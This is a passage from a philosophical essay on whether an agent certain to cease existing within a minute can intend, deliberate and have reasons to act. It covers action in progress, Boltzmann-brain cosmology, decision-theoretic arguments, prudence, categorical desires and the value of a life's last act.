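So far the belief condition seems to rule out intending anything that the agent can't finish, but people often do things that they never finish. Anscombe observed in *Intention* (1957) that you can be doing something that you never end up having done, if it takes time and is interrupted. A woman hit by a bus halfway across a road was crossing the road, though she never crossed it. "She was crossing" describes an action in progress, whether or not it is completed. This is a feature of Ferrero's telic actions, which aim at an end-point.

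Michael Thompson made action in progress central to his theory in *Life and Action* (2008). We often explain one action by another that is still under way, as when a man says that he is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette. The explanation can be true even if the omelette never gets made. Thompson also argues that when someone intentionally pushes a stone from one place to another, there is some point along the way to which he has also pushed it intentionally. If so, an agent whose action is interrupted would normally have completed a smaller one, as the woman on the road had walked as far as the middle.

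Thompson's approach also gives a reason to doubt the belief theory. If what you intend is an action, such as crossing the road, your intention may not be a belief that could turn out false when something stops you. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that people normally express an intention by saying what they will do. If you say "I will go to Peter's party" and then don't go, what you said was false. This seems right in the party case, but a person halfway across a road expresses her intention at least as naturally by saying "I'm crossing", which would be true even if a bus were about to hit her.

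None of these examples involves an agent who knows that it won't finish. Suppose the one-minute agent steps off the kerb of a road so wide that it takes three minutes to cross. If someone asks what it is doing, "crossing the road" would be a strange answer, because the agent expects to be gone before it is halfway across. "Getting as far as I can" would be a better one. So certainty about its end seems to affect which actions an agent is performing, as well as which ones it completes.

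It doesn't always have this effect, though. A pianist on a sinking ship might sit down to play a half-hour sonata, knowing that the water will reach him in ten minutes. It is natural to say that he is playing the sonata, and he would say so himself. Part of the explanation may be that he can play the opening well, and enjoy it, whether or not he reaches the end. By contrast, the first third of a road crossing is usually worth nothing to someone who wants to be on the other side.

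The one-minute agent can also start a long project if it has good reason to expect that someone else will continue it, like the mason in Bratman's example of cathedral building.

### Finishing, beginning and trying

Now suppose the stranger's door has no switch, and someone has to open it by turning a wheel for ten minutes. The agent still has only one minute.

If the agent knows all this and nobody else is around, then on Marušić and Schwenkler's theory it can't intend to finish opening the door, because it doesn't believe that it will. Ludwig could say that it can still intend this, but it would be hard to explain what the intention adds. The agent would turn the wheel in the same way for the same minute if it intended only to turn it as far as possible.

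The agent can certainly intend to begin turning the wheel. It believes it will turn the wheel for a minute, and if it does, it has carried out that intention completely. Whether there is any point in beginning is a separate question. If the wheel stays where the agent leaves it, a passer-by will need only nine minutes to free the stranger, but if it springs back as soon as the agent lets go, the agent will have achieved nothing for him.

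Intending to try usually requires some doubt about the outcome. Suppose the agent has heard that the wheel sometimes slips and opens the door early. Then it can turn the wheel to try to free the stranger without having to believe that it will succeed. If it is certain that it will fail, it may still have a reason to try, as the man with the dead battery had a reason to turn the key. The stranger might be glad to hear the wheel turning. But then the agent could just as well intend to comfort the stranger, which it expects to do.

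These distinctions hardly matter for the original switch. The agent can begin to press it, try to press it and finish pressing it within about a second, believing throughout that it will succeed. If the door opens after the agent is gone, the agent can also intend the stranger's release, because it believes that its press will bring this about. To maintain that certainty of its own end prevents this agent from intending anything, a defender of the argument from agency would need to hold that an agent must expect to exist after its action is complete. Marušić and Schwenkler's theory, the strictest of those above, contains no such requirement. It requires the agent to believe that it will do what it intends, and the agent can believe this while also believing that it will do nothing else.

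## Whether to ignore the possibility that one is about to vanish

The one-minute agent is certain that it will cease to exist. An agent that thinks this is only likely has to decide how much weight to give the possibility. Some theories in cosmology seem to put you in that position. They suggest that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, a brain that formed by chance a moment ago with false memories of a long life and will probably be gone in another moment.

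Nobody plans their day around the possibility that they are about to vanish. One defence of ignoring it is that if you are a Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance and vanishes almost at once, your choices make no difference, so you may as well choose as if you weren't one. This argument is about what to do, and it leaves open whether you could ever have good reason to believe that you are a Boltzmann brain.

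### Why some cosmologies imply brains like yours

A gas in a sealed box spreads out evenly, but its particles keep moving at random, and very rarely some of them gather in one corner. Physicists measure the gas's disorder as entropy. The probability of entropy falling by ΔS through chance is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so large drops are exponentially rarer than small ones.

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our whole world might be a chance departure from disorder. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Forcing Anthropics* (2009) objects that a region the size of the visible universe is far less likely to fall into order than a handful of particles that form one conscious thought and then dissolve. If observers arise by chance, nearly all of them should be about as small and short-lived as an observer can be.

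Whether such brains exist in large numbers depends mostly on how long the universe lasts. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, compares two imaginary universes, each about as large as the part of ours that we can observe. In both, at most about 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers evolve, even on very generous assumptions. One universe lasts for 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of ours, and the other for about e^(10¹²²) seconds. Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, and estimates that one forms by chance at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). This number is so small that it hardly matters whether we mean per second or per century. The short-lived universe will almost certainly never contain a Boltzmann brain. For the long-lived one, we multiply the rate by the lifetime:

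e^(−10⁶⁶) × e^(10¹²²) ≈ e^(10¹²²).

Subtracting 10⁶⁶ from 10¹²² makes almost no difference, so this universe contains vastly more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers. Most of them are nothing like you, but there are so many that those with exactly your present thoughts and apparent memories would still far outnumber the ordinary people who have them.

Our own universe may be long-lived. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, space keeps expanding and matter thins out toward nothing. But quantum effects should keep empty space very slightly warm. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* gives a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. If empty space behaves like a gas at that temperature and lasts forever, brains will keep forming.

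The last step is a principle of indifference. If several observers have exactly your experiences, you can't tell from those experiences which of them you are, so you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of them. In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard imagines 1,000 such observers, 999 of whom are Boltzmann brains. By this principle, you should be 99.9% confident that you are a Boltzmann brain.

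Each step has critics. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space settles into a quantum state in which nothing ever happens, so no brains form, though he admits this is controversial. Maggiani thinks we shouldn't trust ΛCDM over the enormous timescales on which Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary observers, just as physicists don't trust quantum field theory at extremely short distances. Some philosophers also doubt that matter thrown together by chance, with no evolutionary past, would be conscious.

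It is also unclear how long a Boltzmann brain would last. Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, describe most of them as momentary and allow a tenth of a second for a thought. Carroll thinks they form slowly, because their formation is usually the reverse of their decay, and a brain in empty space might freeze and then crumble gradually. But a frozen brain presumably isn't thinking, so its mental life could be very short even if its matter holds together for a long time.

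### The runaway train

Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't explain why he wasn't a Boltzmann brain without relying on ideas he found confused. In *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar*, a reply from 2010, the author has no idea how to estimate the probability of being one, but follows the rule that you can safely ignore any possible state of the universe in which your actions are irrelevant to your utility (roughly, how well things go by your own standards).

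In one example, a passenger is on a runaway train heading for a cliff. She has two buttons in front of her, one marked "eject" and the other "self-destruct painfully". An all-knowing and truthful being tells her there is a 50% chance that both buttons are fake and she will die whatever she does. She should obviously press "eject". If the chance is 99%, she has more reason to be sad, but she should still press it. She should also press it if she has no idea what the chance is.

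We can put this formally. Let p be the probability that you are about to vanish. Let V(a) be the value of an act a if you vanish, and S(a) its value if you survive. The expected utility of the act is

EU(a) = p·V(a) + (1−p)·S(a).

To compare it with another act b, we subtract:

EU(a) − EU(b) = p·[V(a) − V(b)] + (1−p)·[S(a) − S(b)].

The first term drops out of every comparison only if V is the same for every act, as it is on the train. Suppose going over the cliff is worth 0, escaping is worth 100, and a painful death is worth −100. With a 99% chance that the buttons are fake, pressing "eject" is worth 1 and pressing "self-destruct" is worth −1. "Eject" is the better choice at any p below 1. At p = 1 the two buttons are equally good, and a passenger who knew this would fail Pereboom's efficacy condition for deliberating about escape.

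So the rule is correct when you are powerless, which isn't the same as being about to vanish. Suppose the passenger also has a phone, and has time either to press "eject" or to call her daughter to say goodbye. The call is worth something even if the buttons are fake, so she can no longer ignore that possibility. If there is a 99% chance that the buttons are fake, she should probably make the call.

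The one-minute agent is like the passenger with the phone. The agent vanishes whichever switch it presses, but its choice determines whether the stranger gets out, so V differs between the switches.

A Boltzmann brain seems a better fit for the rule, because it usually has nobody to rescue and nothing to press. Davenport and Olum consider an extreme kind, which would exist only as a fluctuation of the vacuum and could never send out a lasting signal. They argue that it could still matter for some purposes even though its thoughts can't affect anything else, because the same would be true of an ordinary person in a perfectly sealed box, and it would be very strange to stop counting her among the observers you might be. What she thinks about also affects how her time in the box goes. If a Boltzmann brain lasts long enough to enjoy or suffer anything, V may differ between its options too.

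### Exercise or chocolate

Suppose you can spend the next hour exercising or eating chocolate, and you think you will probably vanish when the hour is over. Exercise is worth −1 now and 50 later, if you survive. Chocolate is worth 1 now and nothing later. If you vanish, exercise is worth −1 and chocolate 1, so the first term doesn't drop out. The last column of the table shows the case in which you enjoy both equally.

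| Chance of vanishing after the hour | Exercise | Chocolate | Exercise, if it is as pleasant as chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 24 | 1 | 26 |
| **0.9** | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| **0.96** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **0.99** | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **1** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Exercise is the better choice only if p is below 0.96. If exercise and chocolate are equally pleasant, V is the same for both and exercise is better at any p below 1, as in the train case. More generally, giving up d now for a later benefit g is worthwhile only if p is less than 1 − d/g. Here d is 2, because you lose the chocolate as well as suffering the exercise, and g is 50.

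This makes the rule much less useful against Boltzmann brains. If Carroll's long-lived universe is real and the principle of indifference is correct, then 1 − p is something like e^(−10¹²²), and no future benefit that anyone could describe would justify even a slight sacrifice now. On these assumptions, you shouldn't press a button that would save 10⁴⁰ lives in the world you seem to live in if pressing it were a little unpleasant.

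One reply is that most Boltzmann brains wouldn't last the hour. Let r be the chance that you last the hour and then vanish, and s the chance that you survive it and go on living. In the remaining cases you vanish immediately, before you can exercise or eat anything, so V is the same for both options. These cases don't affect the choice, even if their probability is 99.9999%. Exercise is 48 better if you go on living and 2 worse if you vanish after an hour, so it is the better choice whenever 48s is greater than 2r.

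This reply justifies exercise only if r isn't much larger than s, and r probably is much larger in the long-lived universe. Carroll points out that the most common fluctuations with any given feature will be as close to complete disorder as that feature allows. A person with an hour's supply of air and chocolate is far less likely to form than a brain that lasts an instant. But if the universe lasts long enough, even these people will outnumber the ones who evolved after the Big Bang.

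### Brains that last for a few seconds

Stuart Armstrong, who has written about how to make decisions if Boltzmann brains exist, claims that if a Boltzmann brain has time for only one decision before it vanishes, the decision is irrelevant. The decision matters only if the brain lasts for about a second or more and its later experiences depend on what it decided. Deciding to be happy would be pointless if random pain flooded your brain straight afterwards.

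This seems right about a decision whose whole point is a later experience. It is less clearly right when making the decision is itself pleasant, since a present experience may be worth having for its own sake. It doesn't apply to an agent like the one-minute agent, which could vanish right after a single press and still have freed the stranger.

For brains that last a little longer, Armstrong gives two formulas. The first uses causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes. Let P_B be the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain right now. If you are an ordinary person, H(a) is the happiness that act a brings you and U(a) is the value of everything else you care about. H_B(a) and U_B(a) are the same quantities if you are a Boltzmann brain. The value of the act is

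P_B·[U_B(a) + H_B(a)] + (1−P_B)·[U(a) + H(a)].

A brain that lasts for ten seconds or less has almost no influence on the wider world, so Armstrong leaves out U_B:

P_B·H_B(a) + (1−P_B)·[U(a) + H(a)].

This is the earlier formula with V(a) reduced to the brain's happiness. Suppose you seem to be driving, and you could close your eyes for five seconds to enjoy a memory. Closing them is worth 1 if you are a Boltzmann brain and −1,000 if you really are on a motorway. Keeping them open is worth 0 either way. You should close your eyes only if the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain is above 1,000/1,001.

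The second formula uses functional decision theory, on which you choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure does wherever it runs. For someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, the value of an act is

U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b)·H_b(a).

The sum covers every short-lived brain b that will do a if and only if you do. P(b) is the probability that b exists, and H_b(a) is how happy b is if it does a. The probability that you are a Boltzmann brain isn't in the sum, so even if you were sure that you are an ordinary person, the happiness of enough brains could outweigh everything else you care about.

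It doesn't follow that you should try to be happy all the time for the sake of your duplicates. If you are happy this afternoon, the brains that count as your duplicates are happy ones, but the same number of happy and unhappy brains would have existed anyway. Armstrong thinks your choice affects your duplicates only when you make it by thinking about this very problem, because otherwise their decisions don't depend on the same reasoning as yours.

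Even then, few brains may belong in the sum. Armstrong thinks Boltzmann brains that arise from quantum fluctuations are generally very short-lived, and he suspects they don't obey normal causality. Such a brain might match your thoughts exactly when you decide to relax, but if its next state is random, that decision won't cause it to relax.

### Choosing for all one's duplicates

*Momentism ethics for Boltzmann brains* nevertheless recommends enjoying the moment. Its author concedes that a Boltzmann brain has very little causal influence, but suggests that by relaxing you could "evidentially" be deciding what infinitely many similar brains do. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things are. Others use the idea of a shared choice to defend exercise, because if you eat the chocolate, so will the versions of you who are ordinary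 people, and they will need to be fit.

Both sides treat the choice as a policy for everyone in your state of mind. Suppose that N of your duplicates are brains that last for an hour, M are ordinary people, and all of them choose as you do. If everyone exercises, the total value is 49M − N. If everyone eats chocolate, it is M + N. Exercising is better if there are fewer than 24 brains for each ordinary person. At 24 to 1, the chance that you are one of the brains is 24/25, or 0.96, so treating the choice as a policy does not by itself change the threshold.

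The result changes if you care less about the brains. If you count their pleasures and pains at a hundredth of an ordinary person's, exercise is the better choice with up to 2,400 brains for each person, and if you don't count them at all, it is always the better choice. But it is hard to see why an hour of discomfort should matter less because the person who suffers it will vanish afterwards. A more convincing argument would be that the brains' experiences don't depend on what they decide, in which case choosing chocolate can't benefit them.

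The claim that there are infinitely many brains causes a further difficulty. If there are infinitely many ordinary people as well, both policies affect infinitely many lives, and we can't compare them by adding up the benefits. *Momentism ethics for Boltzmann brains* doesn't provide another way to compare them.

### Disregarding a hypothesis and disbelieving it

The train passenger can ignore the possibility that the buttons are fake when she chooses between them, but she should still believe that they probably are. If someone offered her an even bet that they were fake, with the winnings to go to her daughter, she should accept, because the probability that they are fake matters to that decision.

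Some people go further than the rule and recommend treating as false any hypothesis on which your actions don't matter. They say that if the hypothesis is true, the mistake can't do any harm. This shortcut is reasonable for choices like the one between the two buttons, but it would lead the passenger to turn down the bet. It also gives no evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

Another suggestion is that expecting something is an act, so you should expect only what it is useful to expect. On this view, you shouldn't expect to dissolve, however likely it is, because expecting it does you no good. This may be sensible advice about what to dwell on. But someone who asks whether she should expect to dissolve usually wants to know whether she will, and she can't learn that from the advice.

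### Waiting a second

Davenport and Olum suggest a seemingly easy test for anyone who suspects that she is a Boltzmann brain, which is to let a second go by and check that she is still there. Most of these brains last only a moment, so the theory that you are one predicts that you will vanish. If you don't, you can conclude that the theory was badly wrong. Pruss (2022), in *Boltzmann brain blackouts*, recommends the same experiment and adds that you hardly need to wait, since you should expect to be blacking out already. He grants that some Boltzmann brains would last longer, but thinks entropy makes these much rarer.

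You could never observe the result in which you vanish. Surviving could still be evidence, but Davenport and Olum offer another version of the test for anyone worried about this problem. A Boltzmann brain's experiences make sense only by chance, so they should stop making sense almost immediately. If the room still looks like a room a second later, that counts against the theory.

Carroll thinks neither version works. In an imaginary dialogue, one scientist checks a radio telescope, waits, checks again, and finds that the radiation left over from the Big Bang is still there. The other replies that in a universe full of random fluctuations, almost everyone who remembers doing this is also a fluctuation, whose memory of waiting formed along with the rest of its brain.

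Carroll is right that a memory of having waited doesn't prove that you waited. If you did last for a second, the theory made a bad prediction about you, but you can't tell from your own experience whether you did. However, his objection applies to every other memory too, including your memories of physics. If you accepted it, you would have no reason to trust the calculations that made you worry about Boltzmann brains.

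### Cognitive instability

Carroll rejects theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains mainly because they are "cognitively unstable", a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If you conclude from the evidence that you live in such a universe, then you are probably a random fluctuation, and so is what you think you know about physics. You therefore have no reason to trust the reasoning that led you to that conclusion. The theory could be true, but you couldn't believe it while also believing that you had good reason to.

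Carroll proposes giving such theories a prior probability (the probability assigned before looking at the evidence) of zero, or very close to it. He recommends rejecting the whole theory rather than accepting it and assuming that you are one of the lucky ordinary observers, because you have no evidence that you are.

Being unable to have good evidence for something doesn't make it improbable, though. Maggiani reports an example from Kotzen in which a group manipulates all of your evidence, including your evidence about the manipulation. You couldn't have good evidence that this was happening, but the possibility might still deserve more than a negligible probability.

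Elga (2024) objects in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* that Carroll's reasoning seems to apply to any theory on which most observers are badly deceived, including theories about computer simulations. Suppose we set out to build a system that will create an enormous number of deceived simulated people if its sensors ever detect a nuclear war, and none otherwise. If we are almost certain that no such crowd will ever exist, we have to expect either that something will mysteriously stop us from building the system or that there will never be a nuclear war. It would be absurd to expect to prevent wars in this way.

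In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion. He first makes the problem worse by pointing out that either belief about whether you are a Boltzmann brain seems to undermine itself. If you believe you are one, you should distrust the evidence that convinced you. But if you believe you aren't one, you should trust your evidence about the universe, which seems to lead back to the conclusion that you are.

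In his test case, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, without reading the label. Then you look at the label, which seems to say that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you haven't taken Labelscramble, you should trust what you read and conclude that you have taken it. If you have taken it, you shouldn't trust what you read, which was your only evidence that you took it.

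Elga shows that what you should believe depends on what you thought beforehand. In one version, you were sure that the bottle had the right label and that only Labelscramble could make you misread it. You would then see these words only if you had taken the drug, so you should be certain that you have. You can reach this conclusion without trusting your eyes because you are treating what you see as a symptom, much as a doctor can learn from a patient's hallucinations without believing them.

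In another version, you had considered many ways in which something might be wrong. The bottle might have the wrong label, it might contain a different drug, or your eyes might be failing. If a hundred such explanations were equally likely beforehand and equally likely to make you see these words, each should now get a probability of about 1%. You should be confident that something is wrong but doubt that you have taken Labelscramble.

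Finally, suppose Labelscramble makes people see a random string of 100 characters, whereas mislabelled bottles carry the label of some real drug. Almost all strings of 100 characters are gibberish, so being able to read the label is very strong evidence that you haven't taken Labelscramble. None of the three versions involves instability.

Boltzmann brains may resemble the drug that produces gibberish. Their experiences could be almost anything, and as Yudkowsky observes, most of what they see would look more like television static than words on a screen. You are reading sentences that make sense, which is far more likely if you are an ordinary person in a small universe without Boltzmann brains than if you are a Boltzmann brain in a large one. So even if you accept the principle of indifference, your evidence may support a small universe, despite what cosmologists appear to have found. If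 you reject the principle, you can believe in a large universe and still be confident that you are an ordinary person.

Elga also considers the case where the cosmological evidence for a large universe is so strong that an ordinary person in a small universe would almost never receive it. Other strange explanations, such as a conspiracy of actors or a psychotic episode, would then compete with the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, and you probably shouldn't put much confidence in any one of them. He allows that on very implausible assumptions you could become confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, but even that belief would be stable. You would hold it because your experiences were more likely if it was true, and that reason doesn't depend on your memories being accurate.

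His model assumes a disputed rule for reasoning about which observer you are, and he doesn't claim to have settled what we should believe. But if he is right about the more plausible cases, the chance that you are a Boltzmann brain is small, and you should exercise. The rule about ignoring hypotheses couldn't show that the chance is small, because it assumed the chance was high.

Pittard thinks a sceptical worry remains. If the evidence for a huge number of Boltzmann brains became strong enough, the best explanation might be that you are badly mistaken about what scientists have found, perhaps because you are dreaming or the victim of a conspiracy. He concedes that the present evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Even stronger evidence would give you little reason to expect to vanish, since someone whom actors have deceived all her life still has a body that will benefit from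 exercise.

The one-minute agent has more ordinary evidence. Suppose a reliable doctor tells it that it is about to vanish. The diagnosis doesn't imply that the agent imagined the doctor or that its memories are false, so believing the diagnosis doesn't undermine the evidence for it. The agent should believe that it is about to vanish and take this into account when it chooses.

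## To whom the last decision matters

A one-minute agent that believes its doctor still has to work out what it has reason to do with the minute. According to the argument from difference, its options do not differ in anything that matters. People who find this plausible often assume that only things in an agent's own future can matter to it. If they are right, the agent has less to care about with every second and nothing to care about at the end.

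### The axiom of prudence

Philosophers call concern for your own wellbeing prudence. In *Prudence and Perdurance*, Miller and West begin with a simple version of the axiom of prudence, that at any time a person ought to promote her own wellbeing at all times. They think that reasons belong to agent-stages, the short-lived parts of a person that deliberate and act, so they restate the axiom for stages. In their version, any agent-stage is necessarily rationally required to promote the wellbeing of each of its "continuers" (later stages of the same person), at least in part.

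"In part" makes this a weak requirement. Suppose wellbeing consisted in being healthy, wealthy, wise and attractive. A stage could satisfy the axiom by making its continuers healthier without making them wealthier. A stronger axiom would require it to promote their wellbeing overall. Under either axiom, this is only one of the stage's reasons, and moral reasons may outweigh it.

A stage with no continuers satisfies both axioms whatever it does, because it has no continuers to neglect. At the fifth second, the one-minute agent still has 55 seconds' worth of continuers, and prudence gives it a reason to press the left switch for their sake. Every stage except the last has a reason of this kind.

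The last stage may still have reasons that the restated axiom doesn't cover. The axiom leaves out even that stage's own experience, because a stage isn't its own continuer, but it would be odd to conclude that the stage has no reason to mind being in agony.

Miller and West make another claim that looks more threatening, which is that nothing counts as an agent-stage unless it has desires that only its continuers can satisfy. One example is a desire to sit down, which a slightly later stage satisfies by sitting. A sceptic could infer that an agent in its last second, knowing it has no continuers, has no such desires and so isn't an agent.

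Miller and West discuss a very similar case, in which a stage wrongly believes that it is about to die and may have no desires about its own later life. They still count it as an agent-stage because it has conditional desires, the desires it would have if it thought it would survive. The one-minute agent's last stage could have those too. The requirement also seems too strict. Miller and West support it by noting that agents deliberate, intend and act, but an agent with its finger on the right switch can do all three while wanting only that the stranger go free, and that desire can be satisfied without a continuer.

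### Parfit's two theories

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit contrasts two theories of what people have reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, you have most reason to do whatever would make your life as a whole go best for you. According to the present-aim theory, you have most reason to do whatever would best achieve what you want now or, in some versions, what you would want if you knew the facts and thought clearly.

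The two theories usually agree about people who care about their own futures. They can disagree about Jeremy, a thirteen-year-old in *Prudence and Perdurance* who doesn't care what happens to him at 89. Suppose he takes up smoking because he enjoys it. He is making a mistake according to the self-interest theory, but not according to the simplest present-aim theory. For versions of the present-aim theory that correct his desires, the answer depends on whether he would still be indifferent to his old age after thinking about it properly.

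The theories also differ about the one-minute agent, if we assume for now that the rescue does it no good. The pleasure is good for it, so on the self-interest theory it should press the left switch. On the present-aim theory, it should press the right one if it wants the stranger rescued more than it wants the pleasure. A thoroughly selfish agent should press the left switch on either theory.

Neither theory supports the premise that the options don't differ in any way that matters. Even on the self-interest theory, one switch is better for the agent than the other. The theory does imply that the stranger's freedom gives the agent no reason to act unless it somehow benefits the agent, but that would also be true if the agent had fifty years to live. A short life weakens the selfish case for the left switch, because an agent with decades left might give up decades of pleasure by not choosing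 it, while this one would give up a minute at most.

Parfit thought the self-interest theory was unstable because it treats times and persons differently. Its defender says that next year's pain matters as much to you as today's, but that a stranger's pain doesn't, because the stranger isn't you. Someone who accepts only present aims can ask why the difference between now and next year doesn't matter too. Henry Sidgwick raised a similar problem in 1884, in a passage that Miller and West quote. If the self is just a series of feelings, he asked, why should one part of the series care about another part any more than about anybody else's series?

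An agent in its last second has no later parts of itself to favour over a stranger. The usual defence of favouring them, that they are *mine*, therefore doesn't apply to it, even if it works for most people.

### Desires that don't depend on being alive

Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from those that are not, which he called categorical. The distinction helps to show which of the agent's desires still give it something to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a woman who wants to die. She may still want to be warm and well fed if she goes on living, but that gives her no reason to stay alive. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life wants this whether or not he lives to see it, and it gives him a reason to live, because he could help her.

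Once the agent knows it is about to vanish, its conditional desires, which depend on its continuing to exist, no longer matter. Wanting a coat for next winter is one example. Its wish for the stranger to go free is categorical, meaning that it doesn't depend on the agent's survival, and the agent still has time to act on it.

Some categorical desires are less useful at the end. Miller and West distinguish personal from impersonal desires. You might want someone to walk Annie, a labradoodle (an impersonal desire), or want to walk her yourself (a personal one). The personal desire may be a reason to go on living, but you can't satisfy it if you are certain to be gone in a minute. The table applies both distinctions to a woman in her last minute.

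| What she wants | After she learns that she has a minute left | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| **A warm coat next winter** | She has no use for one | Nothing, but she has lost nothing by that |
| **To see her daughter grow up** | She still wants it | Nothing |
| **Her daughter to have a good start in life** | She still wants it | Tell someone where the school money is |

The middle row contains a real loss. The premise about the agent's own future seems most convincing when we think only of desires like the one in that row, but it does not account for the last row.

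Someone could protect herself from such losses by making all her desires conditional on her survival. Instead of "let my project succeed", she would want "if I live on, let my project succeed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this backfires, because death can also harm us by preventing us from having and fulfilling desires, and avoiding that harm would mean giving up every desire worth fulfilling. If the one-minute agent made its desire for the stranger to go free conditional in this way, it would have no reason to press the right switch. The sceptic's premise is nearly true of such an agent, but few people are like that, and it isn't clear why anyone should try to be.

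Williams also thought that categorical desires give our lives meaning, and that someone who lived forever would eventually run out of them and become hopelessly bored. Critics reply that she could keep acquiring new ones. But if Williams is right, the one-minute agent has a good deal to choose for, unlike an immortal agent who has run out of categorical desires.

### A last act in the story of a life

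The discussion so far has covered only how the rescue changes what happens later. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) gives a reason to think the rescue could also bear on the agent's past.

Velleman imagines two lives with the same total of momentary wellbeing. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins happily and slides into misery. He expects most people to think the life that improves is better. If they are right, the value of a life isn't just the sum of how well the person was doing at each moment.

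Michael Slote suggested that goods simply count for more when they come late. Velleman disagrees, and thinks later events change the meaning of earlier ones. If a politician struggles for years and finally wins an election, the struggle was a good investment. If he wins the lottery instead and retires, he may be just as happy from then on, but the struggle was unnecessary. Similarly, ten difficult years of marriage can be the foundation of a happy marriage, or a waste if they end in divorce, even if a happy second marriage follows.

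According to the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), a later event affects the meaning of an earlier one if it limits what we can truthfully say in evaluating the earlier event and which emotions about it are appropriate.

Suppose that years ago the one-minute agent heard someone shouting behind a locked door and walked past. It has been ashamed of this ever since, and that shame now leads it to press the right switch. It has then learned from its failure. If it had pressed the left switch, it would have left someone behind a door for the second time. An eighty-year life contains about 42 million minutes, so if we added up the agent's wellbeing, its last minute would hardly affect the total. On Velleman's view, that minute could affect the value of the life far more.

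A last act can redeem an agent's past only if it is connected to that past. A rescue on a whim would redeem nothing, much like a lottery win. An agent that came into existence a minute ago has no past to redeem. A last act can also do damage, as when someone betrays a friend after forty years of loyalty.

Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, will object that we are confusing a good life with a good story. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* illustrates their argument with two women, Sally and Doris. Doris is happier than Sally in the second half of life, and people who imagine the two lives may pay too much attention to that half. Hedonists say that once we correct for such mistakes, Sally's life is better despite its worse shape, because it contains more happiness overall.

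Velleman had considered a similar objection, that we secretly assume the joys and miseries of maturity to be more intense than those of childhood. He replies that people would instead say that, other things being equal, a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. He adds that when we read the early chapters of a biography, we don't think that fifteen happy years of childhood have already guaranteed the subject's life some minimum value. A hedonist could reasonably answer that we ought to think this, because fifteen happy years are worth having whatever happens afterwards.

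Another problem, which doesn't depend on hedonism, is that a later event can change what is true of an earlier one without benefiting anybody. When a woman's great-grandson becomes president, it becomes true that her baby was a future president's grandparent, but that doesn't seem to make her life any better for her. The agent's rescue is more closely connected with its earlier failure, because the agent acts in response to that failure. But we would still need a reason to call the change a benefit to the agent, rather than just saying that its life has become more admirable.

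On Velleman's view, a last act can improve a whole life without improving any of the moments that came before it. How well someone was doing at each of those moments, he says, is "beyond alteration".

*Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* rejects that restriction and argues that satisfying a past desire now makes you better off in the past. The argument starts with desires that take time to satisfy, which contribute to your wellbeing throughout the time you are satisfying them. Wellbeing and the satisfaction of a desire are therefore already spread out over time, so the gap between them can supposedly be longer. This last step is the weakest, because someone who wants to hear a song is getting what she wants for the whole three minutes, while someone who longs at twenty to save a life and does so at eighty wasn't getting what she wanted at twenty.

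Suppose that satisfied desires are what make an agent better off, and that the door in the one-minute agent's rescue takes ninety seconds to open. Whether the agent benefits depends on when the benefit arrives, and Miller and West list three views about this. On the first, a desire is satisfied only if you still have it when you get what you want, so the agent gets no benefit. On the second, the benefit goes to the stage of the agent that exists when the door opens, and no stage exists then. On the third, the benefit goes to the stage that had the desire, so the rescue was good for the agent during its minute, even though the door opened afterwards.

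If the third view is correct, the self-interest theory may favour the right switch, and prudence might even require something of the last stage. Miller and West restrict their axiom to later stages mainly because you can't normally cause past events. But they allow that, on some theories of wellbeing, a stage can benefit an earlier one by satisfying its desires. An agent that had wanted all its life to save someone could then have a prudential reason to do so in its last second.

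### The stranger, a promise and a cruelty

The rescue does a great deal for the stranger, whatever it does for the agent. He may live another fifty years, work at a job he likes and have children. None of this is worth less to him because the person who let him out had only a minute to live.

The agent's approaching end removes some common reasons for helping people. The agent can't collect a reward, enjoy the stranger's gratitude, or go to prison later for leaving him there. It also won't hear what people say about it afterwards, but it may still care about its reputation for its own sake, or because of the effect on its family.

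An agent making its last decision also has no later regrets to fear. Miller and West discuss a principle according to which, if you expect to prefer something later, you should prefer it now, unless you expect to be irrational by then or to have lost evidence. They imagine Freddie, who on Monday pays a dollar to have kangaroo instead of beef for dinner on Wednesday, knowing that on Tuesday he will pay another dollar to switch back. He loses two dollars and gains nothing. An agent making its last decision can't make this mistake, but it also can't use expected regret as a safeguard, as plenty of people have done when they decided not to send an angry letter because they knew how they would feel about it in the morning.

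The remaining reasons are about the stranger. He is frightened and wants to get out, and the agent can free him by giving up a little pleasure. These were always the main reasons for a rescue, and we would think that someone who saved people only for the medals had misunderstood why rescuing people matters.

A promise is a harder case, because the person who would have cared about it may be gone. Suppose a passer-by promises the agent that she will take a letter to its old friend, but throws the letter away after the agent vanishes. Nagel thinks that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead person. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernest Partridge thinks that we can wrong the dead but can't harm them, and J. S. Taylor thinks that we can do neither. If only pleasure and pain are intrinsically good or bad for someone, nothing that happens after the agent is gone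 can harm it.

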